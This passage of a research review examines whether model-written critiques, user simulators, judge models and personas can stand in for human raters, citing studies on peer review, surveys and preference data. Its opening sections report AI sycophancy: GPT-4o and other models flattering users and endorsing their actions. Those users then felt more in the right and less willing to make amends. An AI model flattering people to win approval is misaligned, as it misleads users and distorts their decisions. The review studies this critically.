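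*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the clicks, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the clicks caused. But the clicks and the favourable trial both came from people, so a judge model validated against the same users could have scored better by rewarding flattery.

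Clearer evidence comes from a controlled experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some talked to a version that endorsed what they had done and others to a version that didn't. Those who got the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher for quality and trusted it more. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to make amends. Nobody knows who was in the right in those conflicts, but the higher quality ratings reflected agreement rather than better answers. The final version of the study, published in *Science* in 2026, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and finds that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

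### Clicks, second thoughts and actions

A person's quick rating can differ from their considered judgement, and both can differ from what they do, such as whether they send a message the chatbot drafted.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to real conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions. But they gave a thumbs-up less often than usual when they had visibly acted on Claude's moral verdicts or followed its scripts. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages to partners, former partners or relatives using Claude's wording or coaching. Many regretted it at once, and a common complaint was that the message "wasn't me".

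By contrast, users who had come to believe something false did not give approval at a lower rate than usual, and most of those who had acted on such beliefs continued to believe them. Waiting for users to reconsider would therefore correct some bad ratings but not others. Cases in which users acted were very rare, and the researchers compared different conversations instead of tracking whether the same person later regretted a rating.

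Behaviour is not automatically a better guide than ratings. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot, and OpenAI's pre-release trials measure usage as well as clicks. A developer who counted daily visits instead of thumbs-ups could easily have released the same update. For the ibuprofen question, it would be more useful to have patients rate the answer immediately and again after a pharmacist has explained the risk, and to record which painkiller they took.

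### Should critiques help people judge, or replace them?

One response is to keep people as the judges and use critiques to help them judge better. Another is to let the model judge wherever people are worse at it. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues gives some support to both. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human answers for those 280 and the AI's answers for the rest gave 89.3%, better than either alone.

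The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When raters saw the AI's reasoning along with its verdict, they did better than unaided raters where the AI was right but worse where it was wrong. Showing only the search results and the quotations the AI had found worked best. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

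Part of that last gain may be due to practice, since raters from earlier rounds could return. In a later round, unaided raters had improved so much that the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Raters also differ in how readily they accept AI suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who liked AI less corrected its suggestions more accurately because they missed fewer of its errors. However, over half of the annotators didn't answer the survey about their attitudes.

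When a judge model rejects an answer that a rater liked, the model may have found a real fault or invented one, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Saunders and colleagues therefore planted flaws, so that they knew in advance what the faults were. They also had the writer of each misleading summary check the labellers' other criticisms. The writers accepted 71% of criticisms from labellers who had the model's help and 73% from those who didn't, so the extra criticisms made with help weren't just a result of labellers deferring to the model.

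To justify replacing people with a model, a developer needs a standard that doesn't come from the ordinary raters, such as planted faults, code that either runs or fails, or a slower check by specialists. Judged by that standard, the model has to be right more often than the raters on the items where the two disagree. A check by specialists still relies on human judgement, and Jain and colleagues likewise counted their AI as right when it matched labels from high-quality human raters.

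Showing that assistance helps requires different evidence. Raters with critiques should outperform both unaided raters and the model alone. They should also be able to reject bad critiques, which the developer can test by secretly including some wrong ones. Ideally, the developer would also train one policy on labels from assisted raters and another on labels from unaided raters, then compare the two policies. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal test but say it was too expensive.

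Human judgement on matters of taste can't be checked by planting a fault. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about human preferences. That seems right for a settled preference, but a click may not express one. A patient who switches from draft A to draft B after reading a critique may have learned something about the drafts or merely been persuaded. The developer could show a second group of patients an equally fluent critique in favour of A. If each group moves towards the draft its critique favoured, the critiques are mostly persuading people. If both groups move towards B, the patients more likely learned something.

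## Do model-written critiques say what the people concerned would say?

A judge model can prefer the same draft answer about ibuprofen as a real bus driver does, but give reasons that would never have occurred to him. This matters when a developer uses the critiques to decide what to fix, or passes them to another model to rewrite the answer.

One way to test the model's critique is to ask a real bus driver for his own comments, before he sees the model's, and count the points they share. Suppose he makes four points and the model makes eight, including three of his. The model's recall is 75%, because it made three of his four points, and its precision is 37.5%, because three of its eight points match his. Researchers usually combine the two in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.5. To judge this score, the developer needs a human ceiling, such as the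 F1 score between two bus drivers.

The other test is to act on both critiques. An editor makes two revisions of draft B, one from the driver's comments and one from the model's, and the driver rates his satisfaction with each. If he likes them equally, the model's critique was an adequate substitute for his, whatever its wording. The two tests can give different results. If he writes "too long" and the model writes a paragraph about dense sentences, the editor may well make the same cuts. But if the model repeats nine of his ten points and omits the tenth, that he also takes water tablets, the revised advice could harm him.

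### Standing in for one member of a group

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports versions of both tests. The data came from 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million, and a language model acting as mediator turned the opinions into a draft consensus statement. Each participant then wrote a critique of the draft without seeing anyone else's, and the mediator revised the statement in response. The 1,662 discussions produced 6,872 written opinions and critiques.

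The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write a given participant's critique. Each model received the question, the participant's opinion on it, the draft statement, and what the participant had written about other questions in the session. The researchers kept 462 participants out of the training data to test the models.

Fine-tuning made both models better at predicting what these people had written, and the larger model did better than the smaller one. In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The fine-tuned 30B model wrote a critique that supported the draft and included the same warning, while the fine-tuned 1B model's critique only supported the draft. Without fine-tuning, the 30B model's critique expressed doubt that the tax should exist at all, although the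 participant had accepted it.

The participant introduced his warning with "as I said earlier", so the opinion given to the model probably already contained it. Some of the model's success may therefore come from restating what it was given. A useful baseline would be to resubmit each person's opinion as the critique and see how much worse the result is.

A model predicted people's real critiques much better when it received their past opinions and critiques than when it received only a demographic profile on top of the basic information. Adding the profile to the past writing made almost no difference.

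For the second test, Jarrett and colleagues needed a definition of a good representative. They argue that identical wording is too strict a standard, because much of a person's style has no effect on the outcome. It can also be too lenient, because small differences in what a stand-in writes can build up over several rounds of discussion. They settled on value equivalence: a model represents people well if the group's procedure leads to outcomes that are worth as much to them, on average, as the outcomes of their own critiques. In slightly simplified notation, the shortfall is

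D = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω_people)], E[Q(ω_model)] )

Here ω_people and ω_model are the final statements that a procedure τ produces from the people's critiques and the model's, respectively. Q is the value participants place on a statement, E is an average over possible outcomes, and L measures the difference between the two averages. A perfect representative has D = 0. Because D is a maximum, this requires the two averages to match for every procedure and every way of valuing outcomes in the chosen sets. The experiment used one procedure and one way of valuing outcomes.

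The researchers replaced one participant's critique, or the whole group's, with model-written ones and had the mediator write a new final statement. Predicted agreement with the statement clearly fell when the critiques came from the models without fine-tuning, but fell slightly or not at all when they came from the fine-tuned models.

A separate judge model compared the new statements with the originals. The new statements came within 13% of the best possible result when the weakest stand-in replaced one person, and within 30% when it replaced everyone. The researchers attribute this to the mediator, which tends to ignore outlying critiques. This is a problem for both the definition and the experiment, because a stand-in for a lone dissenter could write something bland and still pass if the mediator would have ignored the real objection too.

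The main limitation is that no participant read the new statements. The agreement scores came from another language model, trained to predict how much each person would agree. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuned critiques have nearly the same effect on a predicted score as human-written ones, but not whether the people would have accepted the new statements. Jarrett and colleagues call for human validation and describe the representatives as a tool for simulation rather than a substitute for people in real decisions.

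### When real users complain

Unlike the participants in those discussions, chatbot users don't have to write a critique, and they seldom do. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 238,636 user messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It labelled 14.15% of the messages as criticism of the previous answer, 1.26% as praise, and the rest as follow-up questions or changes of subject. A model that writes a critique whenever a developer asks for one therefore behaves differently from most users.

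Users don't always say when they're dissatisfied. For example, they may notice that an answer is incomplete and just rephrase the question. So for each message, Gemini also inferred what the user had thought of the answer and a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models to play the user and write this hidden evaluation before each message. They compared these models with ones that were only prompted to act as users, and with ones trained on the users' messages alone.

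The researchers tested whether a simulator criticised the chatbot at the same points as the real user. They used held-out conversations selected to include many complaints. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100.

| Simulator | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to act as a user | 57 | 67 | 72 |
| Trained on messages only | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Trained on messages and hidden evaluations | 69 | 73 | 70 |

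Training helped the smallest model a lot, but at 27B the version with hidden evaluations did slightly worse than prompting. Most errors were missed complaints, and false alarms were rare for all the models. The prompted 4B model missed 58% of the complaints, and even a prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 35%. Writing out the user's thoughts didn't help with timing. A 12B version that produced only a rating before each message scored 76, against 73 for the full version.

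Gemini scored highest, at 79, but it had also written the reference labels and decided which of the simulators' messages counted as critiques, so its lead may partly reflect agreement with itself. The measure also doesn't account for what a critique is about, so a simulator that complains about formatting where the user complained about a false statement gets full credit.

A separate test used 909 conversations about maths tutoring or writing documents in which real users had rated the assistant. The prompted Gemma simulators' ratings had correlations of 0.24, 0.30 and 0.34 with the users' ratings, from the smallest model to the largest. The simulators trained with hidden evaluations reached 0.38, 0.40 and 0.38. The improvement was statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest, and on maths tutoring the largest prompted model did slightly better than the trained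 one. The users' ratings are better evidence than the labels from Gemini, and they show a modest relationship at best. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in people's ratings.

### Real and synthetic replies

User simulators need examples of what people say, and synthetic examples are much cheaper than real ones. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe spending a month trying to make synthetic examples work. They trained one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each model for producing replies similar to the target. The reward rose steadily for the model trained on synthetic replies but barely changed for the one trained on real replies.

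One of Wu and Khatua's examples is a Reddit post asking whether politics and social media are ruining your life. Models asked to comment gave a balanced answer or, with better prompting, took a side for much the same reasons each time. People mocked the poster, or replied that ignoring politics is a privilege many don't have. Wu and Khatua also measured how predictable the replies were to Qwen3-8B, a model that had seen neither set. GPT-4o-mini's replies were about as predictable as Qwen's own, while the human replies were less predictable and varied much more widely.

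A developer who tests simulated critiques against other synthetic critiques may get an excellent score because language models write alike. However, the contrast with scores against real people's replies comes partly from the reward. When people answer the same post in many different ways, no model can closely match one particular reply, and a second real person would probably score badly too.

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by not requiring the simulator's reply to match the user's. They showed a judge model the user's earlier messages, the user's real reply and a simulated one, and asked it which reply was real. They rewarded the simulator for making the two hard to tell apart. They then gave 360 people the same task. In chatbot conversations, participants picked the simulator's reply as the real one 57% of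 the time, compared with 50% for a simulator trained to match the content of the user's reply. On Reddit threads, both simulators were close to 50%.

It is easier for a simulator to pass for a person than to say what that person said. The same simulator was tested on 100 users from a dataset it hadn't trained on, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the similarity of its replies to the users' real ones at only 0.32 out of 1. Some of that gap is harmless, since the same person could have said several things. But a developer who wants to know what is wrong with the ibuprofen answer needs the bus driver's actual complaint, and a different complaint in his style could lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

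### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write a critique before choosing the better of two answers. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct choices. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so this training can reinforce a bad critique that happened to precede a correct choice.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used human critiques to address this. They had 12,000 preference pairs with a human critique and 48,000 with only a preference label. A second model learned from the human critiques to list the key points that a good critique of each pair should cover. It then marked each point as matched, missing or misstated in the reward model's critique. If m, u and e are the numbers of each, the critique's score is

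q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose a good critique of the ibuprofen drafts should cover four points. If the reward model matches two, omits one and gets one wrong, its critique scores 4/7, or about 0.57. A correct choice earned a reward of 1 plus a bonus proportional to q, and a wrong choice earned nothing, however good the critique.

Compared with rewarding correct choices alone, adding the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 65.9% to 69.2% for a 4B model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for a 12B one. It also improved the critiques. Without the bonus, 26% of the 12B model's correct choices rested on an unreliable critique, compared with 17% with it. Accuracy and critique quality both increased with the number of human critiques, so the human text contributed something that the preference labels didn't.

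Turning a human critique into a single score seems to waste much of its content. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards a model for making the same core arguments as a person. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, this method scored 0.3 points higher than plain training on the smaller model and 0.2 points lower on the larger. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a stricter reward, which multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the choice. A right choice with none of the human reasons therefore gets no reward. A method of this kind also did no better than plain training, though it could learn only from the 12,000 pairs with human critiques. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the inventors of those methods might have got better results.

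Even the best 12B model's critiques had an F1 score of only 19 out of 100 against the human critiques, on pairs where every version had chosen correctly. But 83% of its correct choices came with a critique that broadly shared the human's core argument. Most likely, the model often found the main reason but added points the person hadn't made, or missed the person's minor ones. GPT-5.5 made both comparisons.

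Whether it is enough for a critique to give the main reason depends on how the critique will be used. *R-Align* (2026) checks the main reason. Its judge model picks out the decisive factors in a human expert's explanation, such as a factual error or a failure to follow instructions, and marks a reward model's explanation as incorrect if it conflicts with them. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses no human explanations and trains on whether the reasons are valid and consistent with the choice. This makes the method cheaper to apply and can produce sounder reasoning, but the reasons may not be ones that any of the raters had.

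Critiques written entirely by models have a more mixed record of helping reward models. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had language models criticise every answer in 5,000 human preference pairs, then trained reward models on the answers with the critiques attached. They tried critiques from six models.

Critiques generally helped reward models built on raw pretrained models, and the researchers estimate that one good critique helped about as much as 40 ordinary preference pairs. On PandaLM, a test set in which three people had judged each item, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the accuracy of a 35B reward model from 37% to 51%. But when the researchers started from Command R, a further-tuned version of the same 35B model, accuracy fell from 63% without critiques to between 51% and 55% with them. All six sets of critiques also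 made this reward model worse on ordinary chat, safety and reasoning, though most improved it on trick questions.

The critiques may have taught the weaker models something Command R had already learned, and added noise to the rest. These models are now old, and almost every version did worse than chance on ordinary chat, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Adding critiques may not improve a reward model that is already fairly good.

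### Turning written reactions into scores

In market research, scoring a model's written reaction to a product can give more realistic ratings than asking the model for a number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, tested this with data from 57 surveys about personal care products. In the surveys, 9,300 people had rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a proposed product. The researchers gave GPT-4o each respondent's demographic details, showed it the product and asked it the same question.

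When GPT-4o had to rate the likelihood of a purchase with a number, it nearly always gave a 3, while most people gave a 4 or a 5. So the researchers let it reply in a sentence or two. They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, to compare the reply with five statements, one for each point on the scale from unlikely to likely.

Suppose the similarities to the five statements are 0.30, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50 and 0.43. The method subtracts the lowest value from all five, which leaves 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.13, and then divides each by their total, 0.50. The reply is therefore scored as 10% a 2, 24% a 3, 40% a 4 and 26% a 5, which averages about 3.8. The researchers repeated this with six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

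The spread of the model's ratings became much closer to that of the human ratings, with similarity rising from 0.26 to 0.88 on a measure where 1 means identical distributions. The model also ranked the products much as people did. The correlation between its average ratings and the human ones was 90% of the correlation between two random halves of the human sample, which the researchers used as a ceiling.

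Written reactions improved the ranking less consistently than the spread. With a picture of the product, they reached 90% of the ceiling, compared with 82% for direct numbers. With only a text description, GPT-4o reached 83% through written reactions and 90% through direct numbers. A realistic spread is also weak evidence of good judgement on its own. When the researchers left out respondents' demographic details, the spread matched people's even better, but the rankings became much worse because almost every product got a high score.

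These tests validated the scores, but nobody checked the reasons in the model's text against people's own. Respondents had also written comments on what they liked and disliked, and many were as short as "It's good". The model's replies mentioned side effects, effectiveness and price. Maier and colleagues present this detail as an advantage, and it may help a product team think of problems. But if most respondents had no such worries, the text makes them seem more thoughtful than they were. The human ratings were also only stated intentions, so the method has not been shown to predict sales. In addition, the researchers had tuned the reference statements by hand for these 57 surveys.

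Models did worse on a harder test in *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used a 2010 experiment where Koreans chose instant noodles. The experiment was unpublished, so the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The models reproduced the broad differences between conditions, but not the spread in the number of packets people bought. On that measure, none of them beat a baseline that ignored the conditions and always returned the overall human distribution. Asking the models to reason explicitly before answering made the match worse.

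Converting text to a score has its own weakness, because ordinary embeddings reflect topic as well as opinion. Maier and colleagues had to subtract the lowest similarity because "very likely" and "very unlikely" to buy had similar embeddings. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) compares people's own written opinions with statements they had rated. The similarity between the two texts matched the ratings more closely when the embeddings were tuned on preferences. On one of two surveys about abortion, tuning for the topic raised the correlation above 0.7. A developer who scores critiques by similarity should therefore check the method on real people who have given both a comment and a rating.

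### What peer review adds

Scientific peer review provides several people's critiques of the same work, which the other studies mostly lack. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT's reviews covered 52% of the concerns that human reviewers raised about papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of the other reviewers' concerns. For papers in *Nature Communications*, the figures were 33% and 14%. By this measure, GPT's review was a better substitute for a missing human review than another person's review would have been.

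Most of that lead came from the length of GPT's reviews, which listed a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in the human reviews. Once the researchers controlled for length, GPT was about level with the human reviewers. AI reviewers suggested an action for nearly every weakness, while human reviewers did so for 69% of them. The AI reviewers more often wanted new experiments or analyses, whereas the human reviewers more often asked for a clarification or a change to the text. An author who followed the AI review could spend months on laboratory work when a human reviewer would have accepted a rewritten paragraph.

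Two experts share so few points that any overlap score in this field is hard to interpret without a comparison between human raters. An F1 score of 19 between a reward model and a human rater, for example, may not be far below what a second human rater would get.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged the individual points in reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One AI reviewer covered 26.9% of the human reviewers' points, and three together still covered less than half (46.3%). Of the points the AI reviewers made, 74% matched one that a person had made. The other 26% were just as correct and well supported, but the scientists less often rated them as highly significant. So these AI reviewers seldom made things up, but the points only they raised were mostly minor.

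Low overlap between model and human critiques doesn't show which side was right, just as a judge model's disagreement with a rater doesn't. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) had four AI agents review 72 student projects. It measured what fraction of the human-confirmed weaknesses each agent also found, and separately examined the major AI findings that no human reviewer had raised.

Decisions to accept or reject papers provide a version of the second test. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares human and AI-written reviews of about 8,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average score from human reviewers about 82% of the time. For the AI-written reviews, the figure was 71%. The human scores informed the decisions, so this comparison partly measures whose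 advice the conference followed. The AI reviews also resembled one another, so a second AI review probably adds less than a second human one.

People may still find AI reviews more useful than human ones. In 2026, the AAAI conference gave authors and reviewers AI-generated reviews alongside the human ones, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes 5,834 responses to an optional survey about them. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for research. That is a good reason for authors to use AI reviews to improve their papers, but an editor who wants to know what a particular expert would have objected to still needs to ask that expert.

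## Does giving a model a persona make it judge like that person or group?

If a developer tells a model to judge the ibuprofen drafts as a retired bus driver with high blood pressure, the model will probably sound like a bus driver. Whether it also judges like one depends on whether the developer means a particular driver or drivers in general.

A test on individuals gives the model facts about one real driver and checks whether it picks the same draft he did. A test on group averages checks whether the share of driver personas choosing draft B matches the share of real drivers who choose it. A test on the spread within a group checks whether the personas' answers vary as much as those of real drivers.

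A model can do well on one of these tests by doing badly on another. If drivers are split 60 to 40 between two drafts, a model that always picks the majority's draft agrees with individual drivers more often than one that reproduces the split, but it doesn't show the minority's preference.

### What a persona has to beat

Suppose a patient compares 100 pairs of answers and picks the shorter one in 70 of them. A model given her persona correctly predicts 68 of her choices. Random guessing would get about 50 right, but always guessing the shorter answer would get 70. The model's score therefore doesn't show that it has learned anything about her beyond her preference for short answers, which it may have learned only imperfectly.

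Always guessing a person's usual answer is a fair baseline for a persona only if the developer knows that person's past choices. If the developer knows only her age and job, the baseline should be the most common answer among real people of that age and job. If the persona is a written profile, the same model should also be tested without it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, point out that earlier benchmarks for simulated survey answers lacked such baselines, which makes their accuracy figures hard to interpret.

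### Personas built from demographic facts

Chen and colleagues tested whether four models could predict individuals' survey answers from facts such as their age, sex and education. They used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries.

On the American questions, the lookup table and the best language model were both right 58.9% of the time, while a simple statistical model using the same facts reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time and the best language model 27.7%. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the result.

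The models predicted the overall distribution of answers much better than they predicted individual answers, especially when the researchers asked for a probability for each option instead of a single choice. On the American questions, the resulting distributions were close to the human ones for all four models. So a survey simulation can come close to the overall human distribution even though it predicts individuals no better than a table does.

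These were survey questions, but Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, ran a similar test on judge models. They used 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave for the intimacy of tweets, the politeness of work emails and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. For each text, they compared the spread of ratings within a group, such as Black annotators, with the probabilities a model gave to the five points on the scale. They tested 23 downloadable models, with and without a demographic persona.

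Their score is s = 1 − EMD/4. EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. On a five-point scale it can't exceed 4, so s runs from 0 to 1.

One Reddit comment shows why the study didn't compare only averages. Four men rated it near the middle of the scale, while four women's ratings ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", yet the two averages were identical. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", which only two of the four women had chosen. Its score was 0.67.

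Without a persona, every instruction-tuned model was closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a raw model to follow requests, and most judge models have had it. Adding a persona helped five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, left two unchanged and made five worse. Telling these models to answer as a Black annotator moved them further from Black annotators, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness.

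The researchers then compared how much each group's ratings differed from the average annotator's with how much the persona shifted the model's ratings. The ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Persona and task | Real difference from the average | Shift in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Woman, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

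In the first case the models exaggerated a real difference, in the second they produced one where almost none existed, and in the third they moved in the wrong direction. When personas did help, the reason was often unrelated to the group. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, so nearly any persona that raised the ratings brought them closer to the human ones.

Personas improved the results of raw models, which have had no instruction tuning, in 10 of 11 cases. This suggests that instruction tuning causes part of the problem. But the evidence is limited because each text had only about six ratings in total, so a group's spread on one text could come from one or two people. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

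### Personas built from a written profile

A fuller description might give the model less reason to fall back on a stereotype. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) invented 1,586 people to test ways of adapting models to different users. They took demographics from US census records, added personality scores and core values, and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle.

GPT-4 also wrote the preferences. It answered a question without a persona, then rewrote the answer to suit one of the invented people. The researchers assumed that this person would prefer the rewritten answer, and when GPT-4 played the person, it agreed 96% of the time. The test bed has 317,200 preference pairs, none of them collected from real people.

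A human check tested whether models play a persona the way people do, not whether they judge like real people who fit it. Eighty recruits each role-played one of 20 invented people and answered ten questions. The researchers compared the recruits' majority answers with those of models playing the same person. For GPT-4, the kappas were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, indicating high agreement.

This is good evidence that people and GPT-4 imagine an invented person in much the same way. It isn't evidence that a real person who fits the description would choose the same answers, because the recruits and GPT-4 could agree by sharing a false idea of what retired bus drivers like.

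In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave models 640 profiles of invented Koreans, each with a written life story, and asked eight policy questions from two national surveys. They mainly compared group averages with the survey results. For GPT-6-sol, the share choosing a given position differed from the survey by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. For example, every persona preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, but only 61% of real respondents did.

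The model was no better at getting the direction of differences between groups right. Of 110 comparisons in which one survey group favoured a position more than another, it got the direction right in 49, wrong in 51, and produced a tie in ten. Small differences between the human groups could be sampling noise, but the model did no better on larger ones. Where the groups differed by more than five points, it was right in 14 of 39 comparisons and wrong in 19. None of the other five models got the direction right in most comparisons either.

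The life stories don't seem to have narrowed the gap any more than four demographic facts did. Averaged over questions, the gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with the four facts and 31 with the full profile.

Jang and colleagues had more success matching the direction of group differences with personas based on real people's records. They built 498 personas from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of respondents to a 2017 Korean poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Where real groups differed by more than five points, the models usually identified the more supportive one. Party affiliation may have helped, since it probably predicts someone's view of nuclear power better than age or education does. Most models' estimates of overall support were still far off. Among real panellists who took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction, while the models' figures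 ranged from 29% to 89%.

### Profiles drawn from what people have done

A developer can also derive a profile from a real person's behaviour instead of inventing it. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had a model read real people's film reviews, shopping histories or survey answers and describe each person. They used 30 of these profiles to simulate each demographic group and compared the distribution of simulated answers with that of the group's real answers. This tests whether the profiles reproduce the average and spread of a group's answers, but not whether they predict an individual's answers.

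Profiles drawn from film reviews, shopping or a different survey rarely matched human answers better than a prompt with a single fact, such as "You are Male". With the one-fact prompt, about 15% of the simulated answers on the General Social Survey would have had to change to match the human distribution, compared with 16% for shopping profiles and 17% for film-review profiles.

This happened partly because the model had to guess each person's demographics from the record, so a woman's shopping history could end up representing men. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (2026) distinguishes this fault, where a panel represents the wrong people, from getting the right people's answers wrong. The first fault is easier to fix. When the researchers assigned profiles using people's true demographics, the match consistently improved.

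The best results came from profiles built on the same survey. The researchers used 80% of the questions, along with respondents' true demographics, to write the profiles, and tested them on the remaining 20%. These profiles beat the one-fact prompt in all three runs:

| Run | Answers that would have to change, one-fact prompt | Answers that would have to change, same-survey profiles |
|---|---|---|
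| 1 | 13.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 15.3% |

The gains were small but consistent, and they were largest for small groups, which are the hardest to recruit. However, real people had to answer most of the survey first. The equivalent for a medical chatbot would be profiles based on patients' verdicts on other medical answers, since data about their shopping would probably be of little use.

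In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built profiles from verdicts of this kind and tested them on individuals. They used data from 854 people who had compared chatbot answers, 131 on the website Chatbot Arena and 723 in PRISM. A model guesses which answer a user preferred and why. The method keeps only the explanations that led to a correct guess and uses them to write a profile of the user. It then picks the past choices that best help a judge model predict that user's other choices, and puts them in the prompt with the profile.

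On Chatbot Arena, Llama 3.3 70B predicted 62.0% of choices with this method. That was a reported 4.4 percentage points more than a judge with a running list of notes about the user, and 5.3 points more than a judge with no personal information. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the method also improved on an ordinary judge in 12 of 14 further comparisons with other models, so the benefit is unlikely to be just luck.

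The written profile contributed little to the 70B model's accuracy. The model scored the same 62.0% with the example choices alone. With the profile alone, it scored 53.7%, below the 56.7% it scored with no information about the user. The profile helped an 8B model more. On its own, it raised that model's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.4%, or to 59.2% when the instructions for writing the profile had been refined on the 70B model.

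A reward model given no information about the individual user predicted choices more accurately than any of these judges. Ryan and colleagues trained it on other people's choices from the same sources, and it predicted 71.5% of choices on Chatbot Arena. Adding the personal profiles and examples raised this to 72.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. With thousands of other users' choices available, general preferences were more useful for prediction than a few facts about one person. Personalisation may work better with longer histories, since the median Chatbot Arena user had supplied only seven preference pairs.

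### Personas built from past judgements

If most of the benefit comes from example choices, a developer could drop the profile and show the model only the person's past judgements. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on individuals. Thirty-two trained annotators made a total of 4,200 judgements, comparing pairs of chatbot answers for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and choosing A, B or neutral. Afterwards, they watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud.

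For each annotator, the researchers set aside 60 judgements to predict and drew up to eight examples from another 40. The best all-round setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the annotator's spoken reasons, correctly predicted 58.1% of harmlessness judgements and 55.8% of helpfulness judgements. These results were 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points better than the same model's with no examples. The spoken reasons helped more than any other information, but collecting them took about five times as long per item as recording clicks and timings. Including the clicks and timings usually made the predictions worse.

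The comparison with a model that has seen no examples overstates the method's advantage, because some annotators tend to repeat the same answer. On harmlessness, 44% of all answers were "neutral", and a rule that always predicts an annotator's own most common answer benefits from this. PERSONAJUDGE scored 1.9 points below that rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, but neither difference was statistically significant. On this evidence, a developer could do about as well by always predicting each person's most frequent past answer.

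He and colleagues argue that the method still captures something individual, and they are probably right. Swapping in another annotator's examples significantly lowered accuracy, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. The method also recovered 36% to 37% of the answers where an annotator had disagreed with the majority. The researchers stress that predicting the majority would recover none of these, but picking one of the three options at random would recover a third, so this figure adds little support.

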